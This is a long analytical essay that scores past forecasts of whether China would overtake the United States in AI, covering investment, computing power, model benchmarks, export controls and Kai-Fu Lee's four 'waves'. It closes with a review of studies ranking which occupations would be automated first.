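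Lee's confidence in Chinese engineers looks justified. MacroPolo, another think tank, tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference and found that 47% of the top fifth in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. Chinese institutions employed 28% of this group, up from 11% three years earlier, while American institutions employed 42%. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists a deep pool of AI engineers among China's main strengths, but rates the United States as still ahead in frontier models and advanced computing power.

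The gap in private investment has grown. Stanford reports that American AI companies received $67 billion in 2023 and Chinese ones $8 billion. In 2024 the figures were $109 billion and $9 billion. They leave out much of the Chinese government's spending, so the real difference is smaller, but state funds would have to be very large to close a gap of $100 billion a year.

The difference in computing power may be larger still. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the growing gap between Chinese and American models, cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's total. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence of national totals, and DeepSeek is smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. But DeepSeek has been among China's strongest AI developers, and it has had to compete with a small fraction of OpenAI's hardware.

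### Frontier models and the verdicts

The most direct way to judge which country leads is to compare each country's best models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14).

The lag here is the time since American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch's index when it came out in September 2025. OpenAI's o3, released five months earlier, had scored 146.8. The margins of error overlap, so Alibaba was about five months behind, or slightly more.

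The popular forecasts were therefore wrong. China did not surpass the United States around 2025, as the *Defense One* headline said it would, and had not caught up in 2023. Schmidt's own estimate was more accurate. He was right that the American lead would last five years, but wrong if he meant that the two countries would be level by late 2022. That second part is hard to judge because he said "possibly".

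The forecast was probably also wrong about industrial value, which Lee could say he meant rather than the quality of the best models. There is no agreed measure of industrial value, and his examples of successful Chinese applications were real. But investors put more than eight times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with China having caught up commercially. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also challenges the idea that China is especially good at putting AI to use, citing Chinese businesses' limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

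The State Council's targets were easier to meet. The 2025 target covered only "some technologies and applications", and China met it with its open-weight models, which were among the best in the world. China met the 2020 target in speech and image recognition, where its companies were already strong in 2017, but missed it in large language models, which turned out to matter most, because no Chinese model equaled GPT-3 that year.

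### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", because the best American model was only 2.7% ahead. Such a small lead seems to contradict the claim that Chinese models are seven months behind.

The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with the results of games. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is

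1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The gap was 39 points, which means that people should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is a small lead, but 2.7% is not a meaningful measure of it. That percentage comes from dividing 39 by the top ratings, which were around 1,450, and the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena had added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the same votes would have given a gap of 1.6%, and if it had subtracted 1,000, almost 9%.

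Even the 56% mainly shows that both models answer everyday questions well. Harder tests separate them much more clearly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
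|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | Private | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | From a public platform | 71% | 32% |

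Both models get close to full marks on the first two tests, so their scores can differ by only a few percentage points, though DeepSeek's model still made two and a half times as many mistakes on the science test. The gaps are largest on long practical tasks and on questions that developers can't easily prepare for. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was level with American models that were only two months old.

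CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 overall and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times as high, and it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI is an American agency with an obvious interest in the outcome, but it committed to its set of tests in advance, and its estimate is close to Epoch's average.

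News reports continued to give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Readers can't tell from these percentages how many months behind China is without knowing how quickly scores on the same scale rise.

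### The argument over Kimi K3

The strongest evidence that China had caught up came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's web-page-building test. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Fedasiuk argued Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

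In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out how far Kimi K3 lagged behind American models on two indexes by comparing its release date with those of the American models that scored just above and just below it. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Kimi K3 came third, the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on preliminary results.

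The indexes differ because they weight tests differently. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was particularly good at coding. Epoch's method accounts for each test's difficulty and how well it distinguishes between strong models. Epoch also included hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than an American model from seven months earlier. The shorter lag is a reasonable estimate for someone choosing a coding assistant, but the longer one is better evidence of general capability.

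Both figures describe the past. Looking ahead, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would take more than eight months to reach the current American level. The estimate took that level from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations in April. If the leading companies hold back their best systems, comparing public releases understates the gap.

A week after the announcement, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In another test, each model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and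 Kimi K3 in none. These tests covered only hacking, so they can't settle how large the overall lag was, but they do rule out the claim that Kimi K3 had caught up in every area. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire cited the assessment against Moonshot's claims, but accepted that Kimi K3 was probably the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

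The gap grew again in the autumn. Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. By early December, Huxiu reported, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

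Huxiu compares this with a gap of only four points in January, which overstates the change because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index to give 60% of the weight to non-public questions. But the gap also grew on the new version, from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. In July, scaling01's trend lines for the old index had shown Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but they relied on a few months of unusually fast Chinese progress.

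### Chips, efficiency and open weights

American export controls are the most obvious reason why China is still behind. In October 2022 the US government banned the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The rule covered chips that could both calculate and exchange data with each other very quickly. Developers need fast data exchange because they train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 a stricter rule stopped sales of the H800 too. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of a weaker chip, the H20, then allowed them again within months.

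Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this remote access. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

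The shortage of chips also led Chinese engineers to use less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s and wrote software to work around the slow connections between them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as many.

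According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including those used for V3, the model it was built on. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, took nearly 90 times as many, but the two models scored almost the same on Epoch's index, at 139.3 and 138.7. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that R1 caused such alarm about the value of American computing power that technology shares lost $1 trillion.

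This kind of efficiency doesn't stay in one country for long, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could combine them with far more chips. In spring 2026, CAISI still found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By July, Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In the same firm's tests in December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and scored 15 points lower.

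Chinese developers have also learned directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways to distill models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Nobody knows how much of China's progress is due to distillation. It helps developers stay close behind a leader but is much less useful for overtaking one, and it becomes harder when American companies restrict access.

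Publishing model weights has served China better. Customers abroad who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run its models on their own machines, and the developer needs fewer scarce chips to serve them. In April 2026 the leading open-weight models were all Chinese, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best of them within six points of the top American model. China had overtaken the United States in open-weight models, an area none of the forecasts had singled out. CAISI found in an earlier evaluation that DeepSeek had contributed to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide, although it rated them behind American ones in performance and security.

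### Whether the controls defeated the forecast

Chinese companies were behind in 2023 because they had put less money and effort into large language models, which neither Lee nor most other people in 2018 expected to be so important. US chip export controls don't explain the gap. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first controls, when Chinese companies were still free to buy the same chips. No Chinese company had a comparable model when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

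The argument is stronger for the years since. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing power, and their engineers could clearly make use of more. With unrestricted access to chips, they would probably be closer and might have led at times. But American companies have also had far more money to spend on chips, so the controls have not been the only constraint.

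The controls were also partly a response to forecasts like these. Schmidt gave his warning to change policy, comparing the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, though he asked for more research funding and easier immigration, not export controls. He then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that China could take the lead within a decade if trends did not change. The commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China at least two generations behind. The US government justified its 2022 rules mainly by China's military use of advanced computing, so fear of losing the AI race was only part of the motive. To that extent, Schmidt's warning helped to prevent what he predicted, and it would be unfair to hold the outcome against him.

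Lee has less of an excuse, because he claimed to be predicting what would happen. The State Council had listed China's dependence on foreign chips as a weakness in 2017, and Ding had measured it in March 2018. A month later, the US government barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which had to stop most of its business until Washington lifted the ban in July. Lee's book came out that September. He could not have known about the 2022 rules, but his forecast should have allowed for the possibility that China's supply of imported chips would stop.

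### The targets for 2030

The State Council's 2030 targets are not due yet, but China may already have met the simplest one, a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Chinese officials estimated that the industry passed that mark in 2025. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the line between core and related industries was fuzzy, as Ding noted in 2018, and the officials who report the figure also decide what to include.

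Becoming the world's "primary AI innovation center" is a much harder goal, and the plan includes no criterion for judging whether China has met it. A reasonable one would be that Chinese developers produce most of the models and research advances that others follow. They don't at present, though China has more serious competitors. Gul counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. When CAISI (2025) tested an earlier Kimi model, it also noted the growing number of Chinese companies near the frontier.

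Whether China overtakes the United States depends heavily on whether it can make its own advanced chips in quantity. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the new American restrictions to hurt Chinese developers in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to speed up domestic production. If Chinese factories succeed within the next few years, the restrictions will become much less effective before 2030. Otherwise China's shortage of computing power will probably get worse, because American companies are adding chips faster than their Chinese rivals can.

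## Kai-Fu Lee's forecast for four kinds of AI

Lee's prediction that China would catch up with the United States around 2023 combined four narrower ones. In *AI Superpowers* he divided AI into four "waves" and gave the balance between the two countries in each as a ratio, for 2018 and for five years later. These ratios make his forecast the most specific popular one of the period.

### The four waves

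The waves overlap in time. As Lee explained them in 2018, they differ mainly in where the data comes from and what the machine does with it.

Internet AI uses people's clicks and purchases to choose which article, video or advert to show them next. One of Lee's favourite examples was Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. He considered China and the United States level in this area in 2018 and expected China to lead 60–40 in 2023.

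Business AI uses records that banks, insurers and hospitals already hold, such as whether past borrowers repaid their loans. Lee put the United States ahead by 90–10. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he explained that most Chinese companies had not yet digitised or organised their data, and he expected the American lead to last "probably for five years or longer".

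Perception AI adds cameras, microphones and other sensors. At one KFC in China, for example, customers could pay by showing their faces to a camera. Lee put China ahead 60–40 and expected its lead to grow to 80–20, because China was strong in hardware and because he thought Chinese people would accept less privacy in return for convenience and security.

Autonomous AI, which includes drones, robots and self-driving vehicles, can move and handle objects. Lee again put the United States ahead by 90–10, but he expected Chinese officials to allow these machines in public places sooner.

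*The Four Waves Of AI*, the investor Brown's (2021) summary of the book, gives Lee's five-year figures for business and autonomous AI. The American lead in business AI would shrink to 70–30, and autonomous AI would reach 50–50. Lee also gave 50–50 for autonomous AI in the McKinsey interview.

If the four waves count equally, China's average share rises from 32.5% to 55%. This matches the book's overall forecast, which *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) reports as a slight Chinese lead within five years. But if business AI counts more than twice as much as each of the other waves, the same ratios leave the United States ahead in 2023.

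### Choosing a measure

Lee didn't say what the ratios measured. In the McKinsey interview, he asked who would win in autonomous AI and answered "50-50", which sounds like odds. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he compared the countries by the value of their companies and how much money they made from AI. He argued that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition and drones were all Chinese, even though American technology was still substantially ahead.

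His accounts were not always consistent either. In the book, Lee rated the two countries equal in internet AI, but in the McKinsey interview he said the United States was clearly ahead. A notice for one of his talks, NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, reported his prediction that China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years, which contradicts the book's 70–30 forecast.

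Lee accepted that American research was better, so a fair measure should be about sales or use. The table uses one measure for each wave. China's share comes first in every ratio, and the measured ratios show each country's share of the combined total for the companies compared.

| Wave | Lee's ratio for 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 | Measure | Result in 2023 | Latest full year | Verdict in 2023 and 2026 |
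|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 50–50 | 60–40 | Revenue of ByteDance and Tencent against Alphabet and Meta | 32–68 | 33–67 (2025) | Wrong at both dates |
| Business | 10–90 | 30–70 | Cloud market share of Alibaba and Tencent against Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 8–92 | 9–91 (2025) | Right about the leader, wrong about China's gain, at both dates |
| Perception | 60–40 | 80–20 | Sales of Hikvision and Dahua against the video business of Motorola Solutions | about 90–10 | about 90–10 (2024) | Right at both dates |
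| Autonomous | 10–90 | 50–50 | Driverless taxi rides | roughly level | about 42–58 (2025) | Right at both dates |

### Internet AI: ByteDance against Meta and Google

Revenue is a reasonable measure for internet AI because Lee described internet AI as a tool that companies adjust to make more money from their users. He estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as a comparable American one and three to four times as much data on each, or roughly ten times the data. He conceded in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that Google probably had more users than Tencent, but he thought detailed data on people with the same language and habits could be more useful.

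ByteDance did even better than Lee's argument required. Its revenue grew from about $7 billion in 2018 to about $120 billion in 2023. TikTok, its video app for users outside China, passed a billion monthly users in 2021, and Meta and YouTube copied its endless feed of short videos. TikTok's success also countered one of McAfee's objections, that Chinese internet companies had little success abroad even though Lee's account of their strengths implied they should be flourishing in countries like Indonesia or Egypt.

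But China did not take the lead. ByteDance and Tencent had combined revenue of about $206 billion in 2023, against $442 billion for Alphabet and Meta. China did not lead in users either, since Facebook alone had about 3 billion a month. In early 2025 ByteDance's quarterly revenue slightly exceeded Meta's, but Alphabet's was about twice that of either company.

Lee was more accurate about the direction of change. The same four companies' revenues give a ratio of 22–78 for 2018, so China gained ten percentage points in five years, as he expected, but he wrongly thought the two countries had started level. China's share has hardly grown since 2023, and governments have limited the spread of Chinese apps. India banned TikTok in 2020, and in January 2026 ByteDance gave up control of the American version, keeping a stake of just under 20%.

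Lee had expected China to lead the United States in consumer use of AI by 2023, but he no longer speaks as if that happened. In October 2025, according to VentureBeat, he told a conference that China was "likely" to match or pass the United States in this area, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would move faster than Meta and YouTube.

### Business AI: software and the cloud

Most companies get AI from a supplier, often through cloud computing, which means renting computers and software over the internet. Lee compared the cloud companies to electricity suppliers. In Towson's (2023) retelling of his account, any business can connect to their AI for a fee, much as it connects to the power grid. Cloud market share is a fair test of who collects those fees.

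Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 66% of the world market at the end of 2023, and Alibaba and Tencent about 6%. Smaller Chinese suppliers would add a few points, far too few to reach 30–70. The ratio was almost the same in 2025.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese businesses don't like paying for software by subscription, as Lee said in 2025. At that time he expected the United States to lead clearly in business use. Towson adds that China's state-owned enterprises are slow to digitise. Lee had expected data from mobile payments to help China, since Chinese consumers spent 50 times as much by phone as Americans did. McAfee thought this advantage was modest or non-existent, because American card companies also hold records of enormous numbers of transactions, and two companies controlled most of the Chinese data.

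In a 2022 IBM survey, however, 58% of technology managers in China said their companies were using AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Managers may mean very different things by "using AI", but cloud figures miss the software that many Chinese companies run on their own machines. So the 8–92 ratio probably understates Chinese use, though it's a better guide to which country's suppliers make money from business AI.

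### Perception AI: cameras, face recognition and sanctions

Lee's case for perception AI was mainly about cameras in public places, so sales of surveillance equipment are a fair test of it. The two largest manufacturers, Hikvision and Dahua, are both Chinese and had combined sales of about $17 billion in 2023. Motorola Solutions, a leading American supplier, sold less than $2 billion of video-security products. Including smaller American companies would reduce China's share somewhat, but Lee's 80–20 forecast looks about right.

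The forecast was easier to make than it seems, because Hikvision and Dahua were already far ahead of American manufacturers in 2018. China's lead is also smaller outside its huge home market. Economists at Harvard and MIT counted 201 face recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones, a ratio of 61–39.

The companies Lee most admired did worse than the camera makers. In BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, he said that four Chinese computer-vision companies led the world in applying perception AI. The four best known at the time were SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. In October 2019 the US government put the first three on a trade blacklist, together with Hikvision and Dahua, for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It added CloudWalk in 2020. Once a company was listed, American companies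 needed a licence to supply it.

China had the most cameras in use, but this did not make its face recognition specialists profitable. SenseTime lost about 6.5 billion yuan in 2023 on revenue of 3.4 billion, and Megvii abandoned its plan to list in Shanghai in 2024. Sanctions were partly to blame, but face recognition had also become cheap, and the companies depended on local governments that were short of money. Hikvision's revenue grew from 50 billion yuan in 2018 to 89 billion in 2023 despite similar sanctions.

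Lee's forecast wasn't right for every device with a sensor. Two of his own examples, Amazon's Echo speaker and its cashierless Amazon Go shops, were American. The shops failed commercially, and Amazon announced in January 2026 that it would close them. But Apple is still one of the world's largest sellers of phones and watches, and no Chinese company has matched Amazon or Google in smart speakers outside China.

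### Autonomous AI: drones, robots and robotaxis

Autonomous AI is the hardest wave to score because it combines industries with very different starting points. China was already far ahead in drones and industrial robots. DJI, based in Shenzhen, made roughly 70% of the world's civilian drones in 2018 and has stayed dominant despite American restrictions. Chinese factories installed about 154,000 industrial robots that year and American factories about 40,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In 2024 they installed 295,000 and 34,000, or about 90–10 in China's favour.

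So Lee can't have meant drones or the number of robots when he put the United States ahead by 90–10. Most factory robots repeat a programmed movement and use little AI. Lee acknowledged in 2021 that China had more of them than any other country but that their "intelligence level is still rather low". He called self-driving vehicles the big application of the fourth wave, and American companies did have a long lead in them. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver or supervisor in the car, are therefore the fairest test.

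Baidu's service, Apollo Go, provided 839,000 rides in the last quarter of 2023, though many of the cars still had a staff member on board. In Wuhan, its main driverless market, 45% of rides were driverless. If that share had applied everywhere, Apollo Go would have provided about 378,000 driverless rides in the quarter. The true number was probably lower, since other cities had fewer driverless cars. Waymo provided about 700,000 in the whole year, so "50–50" describes the position in 2023 quite well.

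Robotaxi services in both countries have grown greatly since. In early 2025 Baidu removed the remaining staff from its cars in mainland China, and its Apollo Go service provided about 10 million rides that year, compared with Waymo's 14 million. By October Apollo Go was operating or testing in 22 cities, including some in the Middle East. Counting rides from two smaller Chinese companies would narrow the gap between the countries. Pony.ai had more than 900 robotaxis in November 2025 and ran driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide had about 750 and began driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi.

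Lee's reason for expecting this was mostly wrong. He told The Information that China was two to three years behind in self-driving and that the outcome depended on which government allowed the vehicles on the road first. He expected legal and moral worries to hold the Americans back. But the public could pay for a driverless ride in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, while Baidu didn't get its first permits for such a service, in Wuhan and Chongqing, until August 2022. China caught up because its companies could build cheap vehicles in large numbers and several city governments then let them expand quickly.

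China has gained more ground in robots for homes and public places. In December 2025 iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. Lee said in 2025 that Unitree, a Chinese company, was the furthest ahead in affordable humanoid robots, though he thought the best research ideas could still come from the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as the default supplier of infrastructure for AI in machines and connected industries, especially in developing countries that want to expand manufacturing.

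Lee had a financial incentive to be optimistic in some of these predictions, though that doesn't make them wrong. The Wire China lists WeRide and Megvii among the investments of his firm, Sinovation Ventures. WeRide has done much better than Megvii.

### Can the ratios be scored?

Lee's forecasts can't strictly be tested, because he didn't choose a measure in advance and a critic or defender can choose one afterwards. Someone who counted industrial robots would conclude that he badly underestimated China in autonomous AI, or, if they counted cloud revenue, that he overestimated it in business AI.

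One way around this is to treat the five-year ratios as odds that China would be ahead in 2023. On that reading, Lee gave China a 60% chance in internet AI, 30% in business AI, 80% in perception AI and 50% in autonomous AI. China was ahead only in perception AI, with autonomous AI too close to call. The Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.25. Their average is about 0.19, a little better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% each time.

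Lee's forecast is less impressive when compared with one that assumed nothing would change and used his 2018 ratios as the odds. That forecast would average 0.11 if the United States was narrowly ahead in autonomous AI, and 0.31 if China was. Because there are only four questions, the close result in autonomous AI determines whether Lee did better.

On the most charitable reading, Lee's ratios were rough impressions of where China would gain ground. He expected its largest gain in autonomous AI, and the growth of Chinese robotaxi services supports this forecast. He also correctly predicted the size of China's gain in internet AI and the United States' continued large lead in business AI. On this reading, Lee had a good sense of how Chinese companies would develop, and his main error within the four waves was to expect progress in business software that did not happen.

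### The kind of AI he left out

General-purpose language models don't belong to any of the four waves. They learn from web pages rather than clicks, and although businesses pay for them, they don't depend on a company's own labelled records. Each of Lee's waves consisted of systems that did one kind of task, whereas a language model can write a contract, fix a program and plan a holiday. BCG describes generative AI, the broader group of programs that produce text, images and other content, as the focal point of competition between the two countries since 2024.

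American companies have stayed ahead in these models and have strengthened their position in business AI by selling coding assistants and paid versions of ChatGPT to other companies. ChatGPT also became the most widely used AI app, with about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, though Lee had expected Chinese companies to lead the consumer market.

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that his argument assumed no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, an assumption he said "may very well be wrong". If there was another breakthrough, he said, the United States would probably lead. But Xing quotes him as putting the chance of an American company producing one at "less than 10 percent". If language models count as that breakthrough, a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, and anything lower would score worse.

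Lee's odds were too low even on the evidence of the time. The transformer was a year old when OpenAI released the first GPT model in June 2018, before Lee's book came out. Few people recognised how important either was, so Lee's failure to name them is understandable. But he was over 90% confident that no such breakthrough would come from the country he credited with a ten-year lead in basic research, which is harder to defend.

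## Which jobs were expected to be automated first

By 2018, several researchers had ranked occupations by how easily machines could take them over. The most famous ranking put telemarketers, clerks, drivers and kitchen staff near the top, and writers, designers and software developers near the bottom. It was right about telemarketers and clerks. For many of the other jobs, the order in which people now use AI is close to the reverse of the predicted one.

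### How Frey and Osborne ranked 702 occupations

That ranking came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. A journal published the paper in 2017, and its headline figure of 47% circulated throughout the late 2010s.

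Economists had divided work into routine tasks, for which a programmer can write explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, for which nobody can. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic as an example of non-routine work, but ten years later Google was testing driverless cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that computers could learn almost any task from enough data, unless it involved one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They didn't expect engineers to overcome them within a decade or two.

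They turned this idea into probabilities in four steps:

1. Together with other machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose occupations they felt sure about.
2. They took nine ratings of every occupation from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what workers do. Three ratings stood for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Two stood for creativity: originality and knowledge of fine arts. Four stood for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.
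3. They trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 examples which combinations of ratings went with a 1. It gives each occupation a score *f* and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of zero means 50%.
4. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and added up the workers. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47% of American workers. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations below 0.3.

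To check the classifier, the researchers repeatedly trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it scored the first higher about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels followed a pattern, but it can't show that they were correct. If the researchers shared a mistaken idea of what machines find hard, the classifier would repeat that mistake when scoring the other 632 occupations.

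Frey and Osborne also hoped the classifier would correct careless labels, but it sometimes made labels worse. They had labelled waiters as impossible to automate, but the classifier gave the job a 94% probability of automation. None of the nine ratings it used measured whether diners want a person to serve them.

### Why one study found 47% and another 9%

People often repeated the 47% figure as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their figure was the share of jobs that would become technically possible to automate over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means by 2023 to 2033, counting from 2013. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

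The figure also depends heavily on the 0.7 threshold. All heavy truck drivers (0.79) count as high risk, but no delivery drivers or hotel cleaners (both 0.69) do.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, published in 2016 by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, gave a much lower estimate, with 9% of jobs at high risk both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's own probabilities and kept the 70% threshold, so the lower estimate didn't come from a different view of the technology.

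Unlike Frey and Osborne, Arntz and her colleagues looked at individual workers. They used a large international survey that had asked people what they did in their jobs, and estimated how the risk of automation varied with the answers. People with the same job title often do quite different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of these clerks did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

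Suppose, as an invented example, that an occupation has ten workers and an average probability of automation of 0.75. If the workers are all alike, all ten are at high risk. If three of them only process records and have a probability of 0.96, while the other seven also deal with clients and have a probability of 0.66, the average is still 0.75, but only three workers are above the high-risk threshold. In a later paper, Arntz and her colleagues calculated that 38% of American jobs were at high risk when they treated everyone in an occupation as alike, and 9% when they allowed for differences between workers.

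In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne objected to estimates based on the share of a job's tasks that machines can do. Lamplighters lost their work because electric lights made climbing lampposts unnecessary, not because anyone built a robot to do it. A researcher who assessed a lamplighter's tasks one by one would have thought the job safe. This is a good objection to any method that assumes jobs will keep their present form. It partly applies to Frey and Osborne's own labels, since they also judged occupations from lists of current tasks, although they tried to allow for ways of simplifying the work.

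The dispute made little difference to which jobs were expected to be automated first. Arntz and her colleagues built on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so they ranked jobs in mostly the same order. They also found that the least educated workers were most at risk.

### Ng's second and Lee's grids

Andrew Ng's rule of thumb about mental tasks that take less than a second was easier for managers to use than a list of 702 probabilities. By this rule, jobs made up of many quick judgements are most at risk. Ng mentioned watching security video for suspicious behaviour and removing abusive posts from websites.

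The rule worked well for recognising speech, faces and spam. It was much less useful for ranking jobs, because it doesn't cover tasks that take longer than a second. Many readers assumed those tasks were safe from automation. But a language model can write an essay, which takes a person hours, in under a minute by choosing one token after another. Hardly anyone in 2016 would have used the rule to predict this, although a defender of the rule could call each choice of token a one-second task.

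Lee's book sorts jobs in more detail, using one grid for mental work and another for physical work. One axis of each grid is how much social contact a job involves. For mental work, the other axis runs from optimising a known goal to creativity and strategy. For physical work, it runs from simple movements in an orderly place, such as a production line, to skilled movements in an unpredictable one, such as a customer's house.

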